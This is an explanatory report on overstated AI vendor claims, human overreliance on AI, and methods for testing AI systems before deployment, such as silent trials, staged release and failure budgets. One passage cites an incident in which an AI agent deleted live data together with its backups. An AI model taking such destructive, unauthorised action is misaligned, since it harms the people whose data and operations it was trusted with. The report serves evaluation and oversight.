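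A hospital would also need to know how Pieces defined a "severe" error before relying on its advertised figure. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, 5.3% of an AI scribe's sampled drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm, which is more than 5,000 times Pieces' advertised limit. The two products do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't prove Pieces' figure false.

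Presto's claim depended on human work that its investors could not see. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the ordering system worked. In the original version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began piloting in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

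Presto told investors that its drive-thru AI was "eliminating human order taking" and that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in entirely by a worker in Manila could count as one without intervention. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* quotes Presto as saying in August 2023 that the system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that the average was 85% even by its own definition, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%.

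The restaurants may still have received accurate orders, because the workers were good at correcting the software. One Presto executive wrote that the company could "even get to 95% or more with humans". But that accuracy depended on both the software and the workers. A restaurant chain that expected the software to perform equally well alone would be unprepared if Presto cut the number of workers or if workers became unavailable during a busy period.

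### What the settlements establish

All five companies settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true. DoNotPay and Workado neither admitted nor denied them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The SEC's order against Presto contains findings, but they are part of a settlement in which Presto neither admitted nor denied them. The evidence also varies in strength. The FTC took its figures for Workado from published test results and its quotations from saved web pages, while much of its case about Air AI's performance rests on customers' accounts.

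These cases also cannot show how common inflated claims are, because agencies choose which companies to pursue and probably choose conspicuous cases. All five companies were small compared with the developers of leading AI models. But large, established companies were among the legal research vendors that advertised "hallucination-free" tools, so inflated claims are not confined to small companies.

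The financial consequences were modest. The FTC ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000. Workado paid nothing. The SEC took Presto's financial condition into account and ordered it only to stop breaking the law. Air AI and its owners agreed to an $18 million judgment, but the FTC said in March 2026 that it would suspend most of it because they could not pay. They would pay $50,000 and accept a permanent ban on selling business opportunities.

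The orders do more to control future claims. The order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* bars the company from describing how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep records explaining why its test data suit the expected uses, an explanation it lacked when it applied results for academic text to marketing copy. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, and one wanted Workado to publish the tool's accuracy on its website, but the FTC declined. Workado can therefore comply by making no accuracy claims, in which case customers would not be misled but still would not know how accurate the tool is.

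Texas took a different approach in its agreement with Pieces. According to Fox, if the company advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor. The state filed the agreement for court approval in August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). It lasts five years, though Pieces says the attorney general can cancel it after one.

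The FTC was still pursuing such cases in 2026, after a change of leadership. It approved the DoNotPay order 5–0 under Lina Khan and the Workado order 3–0 under Andrew Ferguson. It approved the Air AI settlement 2–0 and, in its *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), asked a judge to make it binding. In all three cases the FTC applied ordinary advertising law, which requires companies to have evidence for their claims. CFO Dive places the Air AI case among other FTC and SEC actions against "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI does. The Presto order dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence of the SEC's priorities in 2026.

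### Why sellers overstate

One explanation is that buyers cannot check a product before paying. Some Air AI customers paid $15,000 or more for a package whose conversational software was not yet available to them. The buyer with the building company had access but needed months to find the faults. Professional investors also struggled. An analyst who covered Presto's shares thought its "non-intervention" rate meant that no people were involved.

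But some buyers could have checked the claims quite easily. Workado offered a limited free version, so a marketer could have given it ten AI-written blog posts and counted how many it caught. A tool that catches 98% of AI text would catch at least nine of the ten about 98% of the time, while one that catches 53.2% would do so less than 2% of the time. A hospital can't check as easily whether one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error. Buyers' inability to test therefore explains inflated claims about rare, serious failures better than it explains Workado's claim.

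Competition plausibly pushes claims upward, but this is still conjecture. If one seller advertises 98% accuracy and a rival truthfully advertises 74.5% for the same model, the rival looks much worse. Most of the main legal research vendors overclaimed, which fits this explanation, but each might have exaggerated without looking at the others. Presto wanted investors to see it as a technology company with room to grow in a large market, and the SEC's account doesn't show that it was matching a particular rival's figures.

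The evidence is better that sellers gain before others discover the loss. The FTC estimates that Air AI and its owners took roughly $19 million from customers, and the $50,000 they agreed to pay is about a quarter of 1% of that. Presto received about $49.8 million from a share sale in September 2022 and raised another $9.5 million in May 2023, before it corrected its statements. An executive exercised stock options in between. These gains did not necessarily last. In August 2024, after customers and investors had paid, Air AI's owners told customers that they had run out of money, and Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares.

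Managers who have bought an AI system may also exaggerate its results to justify the expense. The Commonwealth Bank cited a drop in calls when it cut jobs, and New York officials kept defending MyCity after reporters found that it gave illegal advice. Both cases fit this explanation, but they don't establish the managers' motives, and the managers may have believed their own figures.

Sellers sometimes pass on claims they don't understand, and a claim can inflate because each company assumes its supplier checked it. Presto's first ordering systems ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, which also provided the performance figures. The SEC found that Presto had not verified those figures and did not understand in detail how much human work lay behind them. Presto had no established process for reviewing its reports to the SEC, and nobody there was formally responsible for their accuracy.

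Ignorance only partly explains Presto's claims. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023 another objected that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns, but Presto did not correct its statements until after it learned of the investigation.

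### Underestimating capability and overestimating reliability

Inflation is not universal, and some providers describe their systems' weaknesses openly. Many leading AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks, and Microsoft warns customers about overreliance on Copilot. The Norwegian students published the poor results that Workado later left out. But these disclosures help only the people who read them, and a customer on Workado's website had little reason to look for a student project.

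If hype dominated, forecasters would also generally expect more progress than occurs, but some recent AI forecasts have been too low. When Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with results on five benchmarks, the median forecast was about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions that its author made in January 2026. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that models can complete already looked clearly too low.

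These forecasts mostly concern capability. The software forecast, for instance, was about the length of task at which a model still fails half the time. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what AI will be able to do while a company overestimates how consistently its current system performs. Claude Opus 5.5's uneven results on repeated coding tasks illustrate this difference between capability and consistency.

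The same person can underestimate how many tasks an AI system can handle and overestimate how reliably it handles them. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 requests a day, spread evenly over ten types. Its manager believes that an AI system can handle four types without error, when in fact it can handle eight, with 90% accuracy on each. The manager gives the system those four types, and it makes about 40 errors a day on 400 requests. If the manager then discovers that the system can handle the other four types and hands them over without measuring accuracy, errors double to about 80 a day.

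Rapid progress can also make a false claim true, so a company that expects such progress may be tempted to advertise the improved version early. Presto's workers went from entering every order to entering about 70% in the pilot, and a later system might not need them to enter any. Future improvements don't help a restaurant that has already planned its staffing around a system that still needs people to enter orders.

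## Why do buyers and users believe the claims and stop checking?

Many organisations skip even cheap tests, such as the one that could have exposed Workado's claim. One reason is that people quickly decide what a system can do from a demonstration or a few questions of their own, so a test seems unnecessary.

### Judging a system from a few answers

A colleague who can solve a hard calculus problem can probably also do long division. People make similar assumptions about language models, whose abilities do not group together in the same way. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these assumptions in a survey. They asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. The 18,972 responses covered questions from 79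 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. Their estimates changed mainly when the two questions needed skills that usually go together in a person, and those estimates could be wrong. In one example, Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed an almost identical puzzle. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

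Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. A program the researchers trained on the survey predicted a 46% chance that a belief would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This should protect buyers, but only if they see a wrong answer and recognise it. A seller who picks the questions for a demonstration can avoid any that would expose a wrong answer.

A model can therefore match or beat another on every question and still do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose a user works out the weaker model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions. It gets them all right. The same user assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. It gets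 only 200 of the 300 right because it can't do the basic calculus.

The researchers also compared eight real models with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and worst when a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model. But in the second case all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The models are also old, and each respondent saw only one answer before revising their expectations. The finding that people generalise about models as they would about a person is more likely to hold for current models than the ranking.

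### Confident explanations

Users also judge each answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the US 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, but did not show it to participants.

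The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

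Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. People used to better performance would naturally guess too high, but that doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across all three models, participants who read a long explanation rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The difference is too small to show that longer explanations made people's judgement worse.

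On the multiple-choice questions, participants then chose their own answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they were more like Air Canada's customer than a lawyer with a legal database. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have given them the right answers.

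### Complacency and automation bias

Someone who works with a system every day sees far more than 40 answers, but if it usually works, most of that experience is reassuring. This can lead to automation complacency, the decline in monitoring described earlier. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for other information. A nurse might not examine a patient because the sepsis software raised no alert, or a doctor might prescribe aspirin because an AI-written note recommends it.

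*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring. This is a problem for employers, who often buy a system so that staff can do other work while it runs. The review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

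### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People with limited attention may give less of it to a system they believe is good. Dell'Acqua tested this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

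He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. He told them roughly how accurate it was, and let them practise with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a bigger bonus. His estimates imply these averages:

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
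|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs spent about ten seconds longer on each application. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can make people "fall asleep at the wheel" and leave the team less accurate. The evidence for the difference in time is strong, but the one-point gap in accuracy could easily be chance. The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that included recruiters' confidence, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

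The table also allows a more modest reading, that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentage. One group read that its AI had made "a few mistakes" and the other that it had made "some mistakes", and this difference may have mattered more than the numbers. Collins also quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with better AI did worse than those with none, which the results do not show.

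His main objection is that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better by accepting all its advice. They rejected about 26% of its recommendations, and their accuracy was about 10.6 points below the AI's. These figures imply that about 18 of every 26 rejections replaced a right recommendation with a wrong decision, and about eight corrected a mistake. Recruiters whose AI was always right still rejected 15% of its advice, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was right more than 99% of the time. Needless distrust therefore lowered accuracy more than overreliance did in these two groups, even though the experiment is famous as a warning about overreliance.

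### Developers who thought they were faster

Software developers can see whether their code works, so one might expect them to judge AI's usefulness better than recruiters do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers worked on large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task had a 50% chance of being one on which they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

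Developers in one study expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, a developer would believe it had taken 80 minutes with AI when it had taken 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting average reductions of 39% and 38%. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts the developers' belief that AI had saved them time.

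The developers recorded these times themselves for each task. Their records showed a slowdown, but they still came away thinking AI had sped them up. The slowdown was hard for any one developer to see because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they understood the work much better than they understood the tool's effect on it.

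The developers were still checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The risk comes when a manager plans around the developers' impression of how long the work takes. If the schedule allows 80 minutes for a task that takes 119, the review is one of the easiest parts to cut.

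The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result does not describe current ones. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these estimates suggest. Some developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

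*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented the second experiment as proof of an 18% productivity boost. As with Workado's 98%, people repeated the number without its conditions.

The new data do not show whether developers have become better at judging how AI affects their speed, because METR could not measure the true effect well enough to compare it with their beliefs. In a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall, a sign that they had some idea of where AI would help.

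Self-reported gains have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. If so, knowing about a measured error made them more cautious, though their estimates may not have been more accurate.

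### When a check stops looking worthwhile

People may also stop checking because they underestimate the error rate when they compare the cost of checking with its benefit. Suppose a check costs €2 in staff time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs €500. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the check prevents an average loss of €4 a case (0.01 × 0.8 × €500), which is twice its cost. A manager who believes the error rate is 0.1% calculates a benefit of only €0.40 and drops the check. At 1,000 cases a day, the manager expects to save €1,600 a day but loses €2,000.

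The check is worth doing whenever the error rate is above 0.5%, so a manager only needs to know whether the rate is above that level. Casual experience is a poor way to find out, because even at a 1% error rate, 100 outputs in a row will often contain no errors.

Human checks may themselves produce a misleadingly low error rate. If the true error rate is 1% but a tired clerk catches only one error in ten, the clerk will report errors in 0.1% of cases. The manager then concludes that the system is excellent and the clerk is unnecessary.

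Dell'Acqua's paper includes a mathematical model of the same choice. A person can make an effort to be sure of the right decision, or simply follow the machine. C is the effort required, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth to that person. Checking is worthwhile only if the machine's advice has more than a C chance of being wrong, so if C is 0.05, the person checks whenever they are less than 95% sure of the advice. As the machine improves, more cases pass that threshold and go unchecked, and a few of them are wrong. With a useless machine the person checks everything and makes no mistakes, so a somewhat better machine can lead to worse decisions. This result assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, so in practice the loss from not checking would be smaller.

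Volume targets can weaken a check without anyone deciding to drop it. At four minutes each, the clerk can check 120 cases in an eight-hour day. Approving a case unread takes 20 seconds, so if the target is 200, the clerk has time to check about 113 properly and must approve the other 87 unread. The share of errors caught falls from 80% to about 45%. A clerk who could tell which cases were doubtful would catch more, but the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at this.

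Even a manager who knows the true error rate may drop the check if somebody else pays for the errors. Suppose an error still costs €500, but the company bears only €50 and its customers bear the rest. At the true rate of 1%, the check saves the company €0.40 a case, the same figure the manager reached earlier by misjudging the system. Because the manager now knows the true rate, better information would not lead the company to restore the check.

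AI can also shift work from one employee to another. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of evidence on AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The data don't come from an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the increase, but they are consistent with the person who writes the code getting the benefit while colleagues do the extra checking. A survey that asks only the people writing the code how AI has affected their work would miss most of this extra work.

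### Do training and interface changes help?

Training can correct a false belief about what a tool does, such as the State Farm lawyer's belief that the software checked its own citations. It is less useful against inattention. The driver in the San Antonio crash understood his car's limitations, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement among developers during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Experience can also make people too sceptical. In Dell'Acqua's study, the AI that was always right raised accuracy by about 17 points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 among experienced ones, who were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

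Wrong answers change beliefs more than right ones, so a course that shows people real failures in their own kind of work should have more effect than a general warning. But people who see a system fail may then rely on it too little, a reaction that Dell'Acqua calls "algorithm aversion". An employer can't measure the course's effect by asking staff how much they trust the system, because trust and actual dependence are often only weakly correlated, according to slides from the National Academies.

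Displaying the system's confidence is more promising, because it can direct users' attention to particular answers. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers showed phrases regardless of the model's confidence and then analysed only the responses where the two happened to match, so no participant used a system whose phrases consistently reflected its confidence.

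The method also needs a model whose confidence is informative, and many AI agents' stated confidence is nearly the same when they fail as when they succeed. A provider might instead protect itself by adding "I am not sure" to every answer. That phrase lowered participants' confidence with all three models, so adding it to every answer would make people doubt correct answers too.

An interface can also slow people down, for example by asking for their own answer before it reveals the AI's. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance. But extra time doesn't give people knowledge they lack. The recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, and were only about three points more accurate. A 30-second delay on 1,000 cases a day also adds more than eight hours of work,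 so pauses are better reserved for decisions where an error would be serious and the reviewer has the means to find it.

Planted errors show whether the check works. The manager in the example could add 20 cases with known errors to the day's 1,000 and count how many the clerk catches. The extra checks would cost €40. They would also raise the share of cases containing an error from 1% to about 3%, which may help the clerk stay alert, since people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. If the clerk catches 16 of the 20 in one day, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. After five such days, with 80 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

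The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A clerk who learns to spot misspelt names will score well but still miss a refund paid under an outdated policy. The company must also remove any planted errors the clerk misses before they take effect, or it will pay money on an invented claim. A clerk who expects traps may start rejecting correct outputs, as the recruiters did, so the manager should count wrongful rejections too. If the clerk catches only two of the 20, last month's low error count probably resulted from a weak check, and the manager does not yet have grounds to drop the check.

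## What testing shows an integrator how far to rely on a system?

Planting errors in a clerk's queue tests only the clerk, so the marketplace also has to test the refund system, preferably before the system pays out any money. After that, customers and merchants bear the cost of each failure. An integrator can do this testing in eight steps, each of which misses something.

| Step | What the marketplace does | What this cannot detect |
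|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the assumed competence | States how many wrong refunds a day its staff can correct | Whether the system meets that limit |
| 2. List failures by severity | Separates a clumsy reply from a wrong payment of £4,000 | Failures nobody thought of |
| 3. Test on its own cases | Runs past requests several times and in several wordings | Kinds of request missing from its records |
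| 4. Run the system silently | Records the system's decisions on live requests while staff make the real ones | How staff and customers would react to the output |
| 5. Test people and system together | Has clerks use the system on requests with known answers | How far attention declines over months |
| 6. Release in stages | Starts with small refunds on a small share of requests | Failures too rare to appear at low volume |
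| 7. Monitor | Checks a random sample of completed refunds | Errors the checkers also miss |
| 8. Retest after every change | Reruns its tests when the model, the prompt or the returns policy changes | Changes nobody announces |

### How good is good enough?

The acceptable failure rate depends on what an error costs and how likely someone is to catch it. Suppose the marketplace receives 1,000 requests a day, a wrong decision costs £40 on average, and its managers will accept a loss of £200 a day. Without a human check, it can accept five wrong decisions a day, a failure rate of 0.5%. A clerk who catches 80% of the system's errors raises the acceptable rate to 2.5%, but one who catches only 20% raises it to about 0.6%. The marketplace therefore has to test the clerk before it relaxes the limit for the system.

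An average loss of £40 can hide a few very large ones, so serious failures need separate limits. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a method for specifying and checking business agents, counts a test case as passed only if every repeated run succeeds. The agent must pass all the cases that test safety, the limits of its authority and when it should decline to act. For ordinary rules, a pass rate such as 95% may be enough.

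*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget, which caps the number of failures per 1,000 requests and sets a lower cap for riskier uses. A critical failure counts as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5. These weights are too close together for refunds, because a wrong payment of £4,000 would use up as much of the budget as six clumsy replies. The marketplace would do better to weight failures by their cost.

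Public incident databases can help with the list of failures. From the AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, for example, an integrator could learn that an agent might delete live data and its backups together, but not how often agents do so. Many failures also never reach a public database. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists poor sharing of incident information among the main obstacles to monitoring, and reports repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor incidents.

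### The rule of three

The marketplace then has to decide how many cases to test. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The software company's demonstration had only 20 answers, so the exact formula is better there.

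| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The demonstration could not rule out a system that gets about one request in seven wrong. The marketplace needs 600 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.5%.

A good system can easily fail such a strict test. One that makes an error in every 1,000 requests has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 without a failure. The marketplace could instead allow one failure in about 950 trials. That test supports the same 0.5% limit, and this system would pass it about 75% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule is less simple once a failure has occurred. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after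 two.

Testing becomes impractical for the largest refunds. If ten requests a day exceed £1,000 and managers want fewer than one in 1,000 decided wrongly, the 3,000 error-free trials would take 300 days. Staff can handle ten requests a day, so the marketplace should leave these refunds to them.

Even rarer failures need far larger tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, takes about 10 million runs. They cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156, compared with random sampling, by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures and correcting the estimate for this. Their method needs thousands of variants of a problem, each with a known answer, which are easy to generate for school mathematics but harder for customer complaints.

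### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble real requests, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. Kim and colleagues tested three small models, each on a different set of maths problems, and found that a single input value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures in each set. One model kept making mistakes when 2/7 of the golf balls in a problem were blue. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed most of the failures. Similarly, if a refund system handles 1,000 requests a day and always fails on gift-card orders, which make up 2% of requests, it will make 20 errors a day that 3,000 clean trials on card payments would not reveal.

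The safest remedy is to draw test cases at random from real requests. If the marketplace already has a collection with too many difficult cases, it can reweight the results to match real use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests. For instance, the system might fail on 1% of 500 domestic orders and 10% of 500 foreign ones, an overall failure rate of 5.5%. If only 5% of real orders are foreign, the expected failure rate in use is 1.45%.

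Running the same request several times helps find erratic behaviour, but the runs are not independent trials. If the marketplace runs 60 requests five times each, it has 300 results but only 60 different requests. If the system's success depends entirely on the request, a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, not above about 1% as 300 different requests would.

Retrying until the system passes also invalidates the result. A system with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. If its developers respond to each failed test by changing the prompt in a way that doesn't lower the failure rate, then trying 300 new requests, the system has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

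The result also depends on what counts as failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore estimates failures in use under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful output, while the broadest also includes missing refusals and gibberish.

Tests for known failures do not show how many unknown ones remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for estimating the chance that the next animal seen will be a new species. The adapted method estimates the chance that the next session with an AI system will contain a new kind of failure, and the estimate stays valid even if the tester checks it after every session. In simulations based on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to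 establish with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%.

This modest assurance requires a lot of testing. When Li and colleagues used an imperfect automatic judge to label most sessions, the number needing a trusted label fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943. The method also treats all failures as equally serious. The researchers acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an extremely rare failure can do unlimited damage. The marketplace has to limit the damage directly, for example with a payment cap that the model cannot change.

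### Running silently, then releasing in stages

During silent running, the system processes live requests but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. At 1,000 requests a day, the marketplace would reach its target of 3,000 trials in three days. But three ordinary days would include no post-Christmas returns, so reaching the target is not enough reason to stop.

The marketplace also needs to know which decisions were right, and its staff make mistakes too. Someone has to investigate each disagreement between staff and system, and a sample of the agreements in case both made the same mistake. Medical researchers often omit this check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer compared the outputs with the patients' actual conditions at the site. No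 formal guidelines existed for these trials, which one of the reviewers called "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's results. Evaluators reviewed the results afterwards and used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case helps an integrator because it ties each claim to a test. To support the claim that no refund over £100 takes effect without a person's approval, for example, the integrator needs evidence that the software blocks unapproved refunds above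 that amount, not just a high average score.

Results from a silent trial can't support claims about how people will use a system. *TRIAGE* explains that a silent trial can reveal changes in a model's accuracy without affecting care, but only a live trial can show how the model's output changes doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* also argues that evaluations are a better guide to clinical use when people have to respond to the tool. The Swedish mammography trial tested its system this way. The marketplace could give half its clerks the system and compare how many wrong refunds each group approves.

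An integrator that already runs one model can test its replacement by replaying old requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI, drawing on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They had each new model write the next reply in conversations from an earlier model, then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release.

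The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming no rate would change, though they did better on the misbehaviours whose rates changed most. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real environment, including its tools. A marketplace would have the same problem if its test copy of the payment records never timed out or returned an error.

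Staged release tests a system in real use while limiting the harm its mistakes can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. Some teams had released their agents to colleagues first, because errors do less harm inside the organisation and experts are nearby. Others let an agent read live data but not change it, or checked its changes in an isolated copy before applying them.

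The marketplace might begin with refunds under £20 on 5% of requests, or 50 a day. At that rate, it would need 12 days to collect 600 trials. If managers expand the system after two good days, or 100 requests, they can rule out only a failure rate above 3%. They should therefore write down in advance when they will move the system to the next stage and when they will send it back. Rabanser and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which an agent must reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it leaves its pilot.

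### Handing uncertain cases to staff

A system that fails to meet the limit overall may still be usable if it hands staff the requests it is likely to get wrong. Fixed rules, such as sending every gift-card order to staff, cover only weaknesses the marketplace already knows about.

Handing over requests when the model's confidence is low could catch other errors. During the silent run, the marketplace would record the system's confidence in each decision, sort the decisions by confidence, and find the level above which the error rate is acceptable. It should then check that threshold on new requests, because it chose the threshold to fit the old ones.

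Having staff review the requests on which a model is least confident fails if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong and staff can review 200. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, the 200 least confident might include 40 of the errors, leaving 10 among the other 800. If it does no better than chance, the 200 will include only about 10 errors, leaving about 40 among the other 800, which is the same 5% error rate as before the review.

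Good calibration is not enough, as the example of the erratic but perfectly calibrated agent showed. Even the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard was barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures, so an integrator should not rely on this kind of handover until it has worked on the integrator's own cases.

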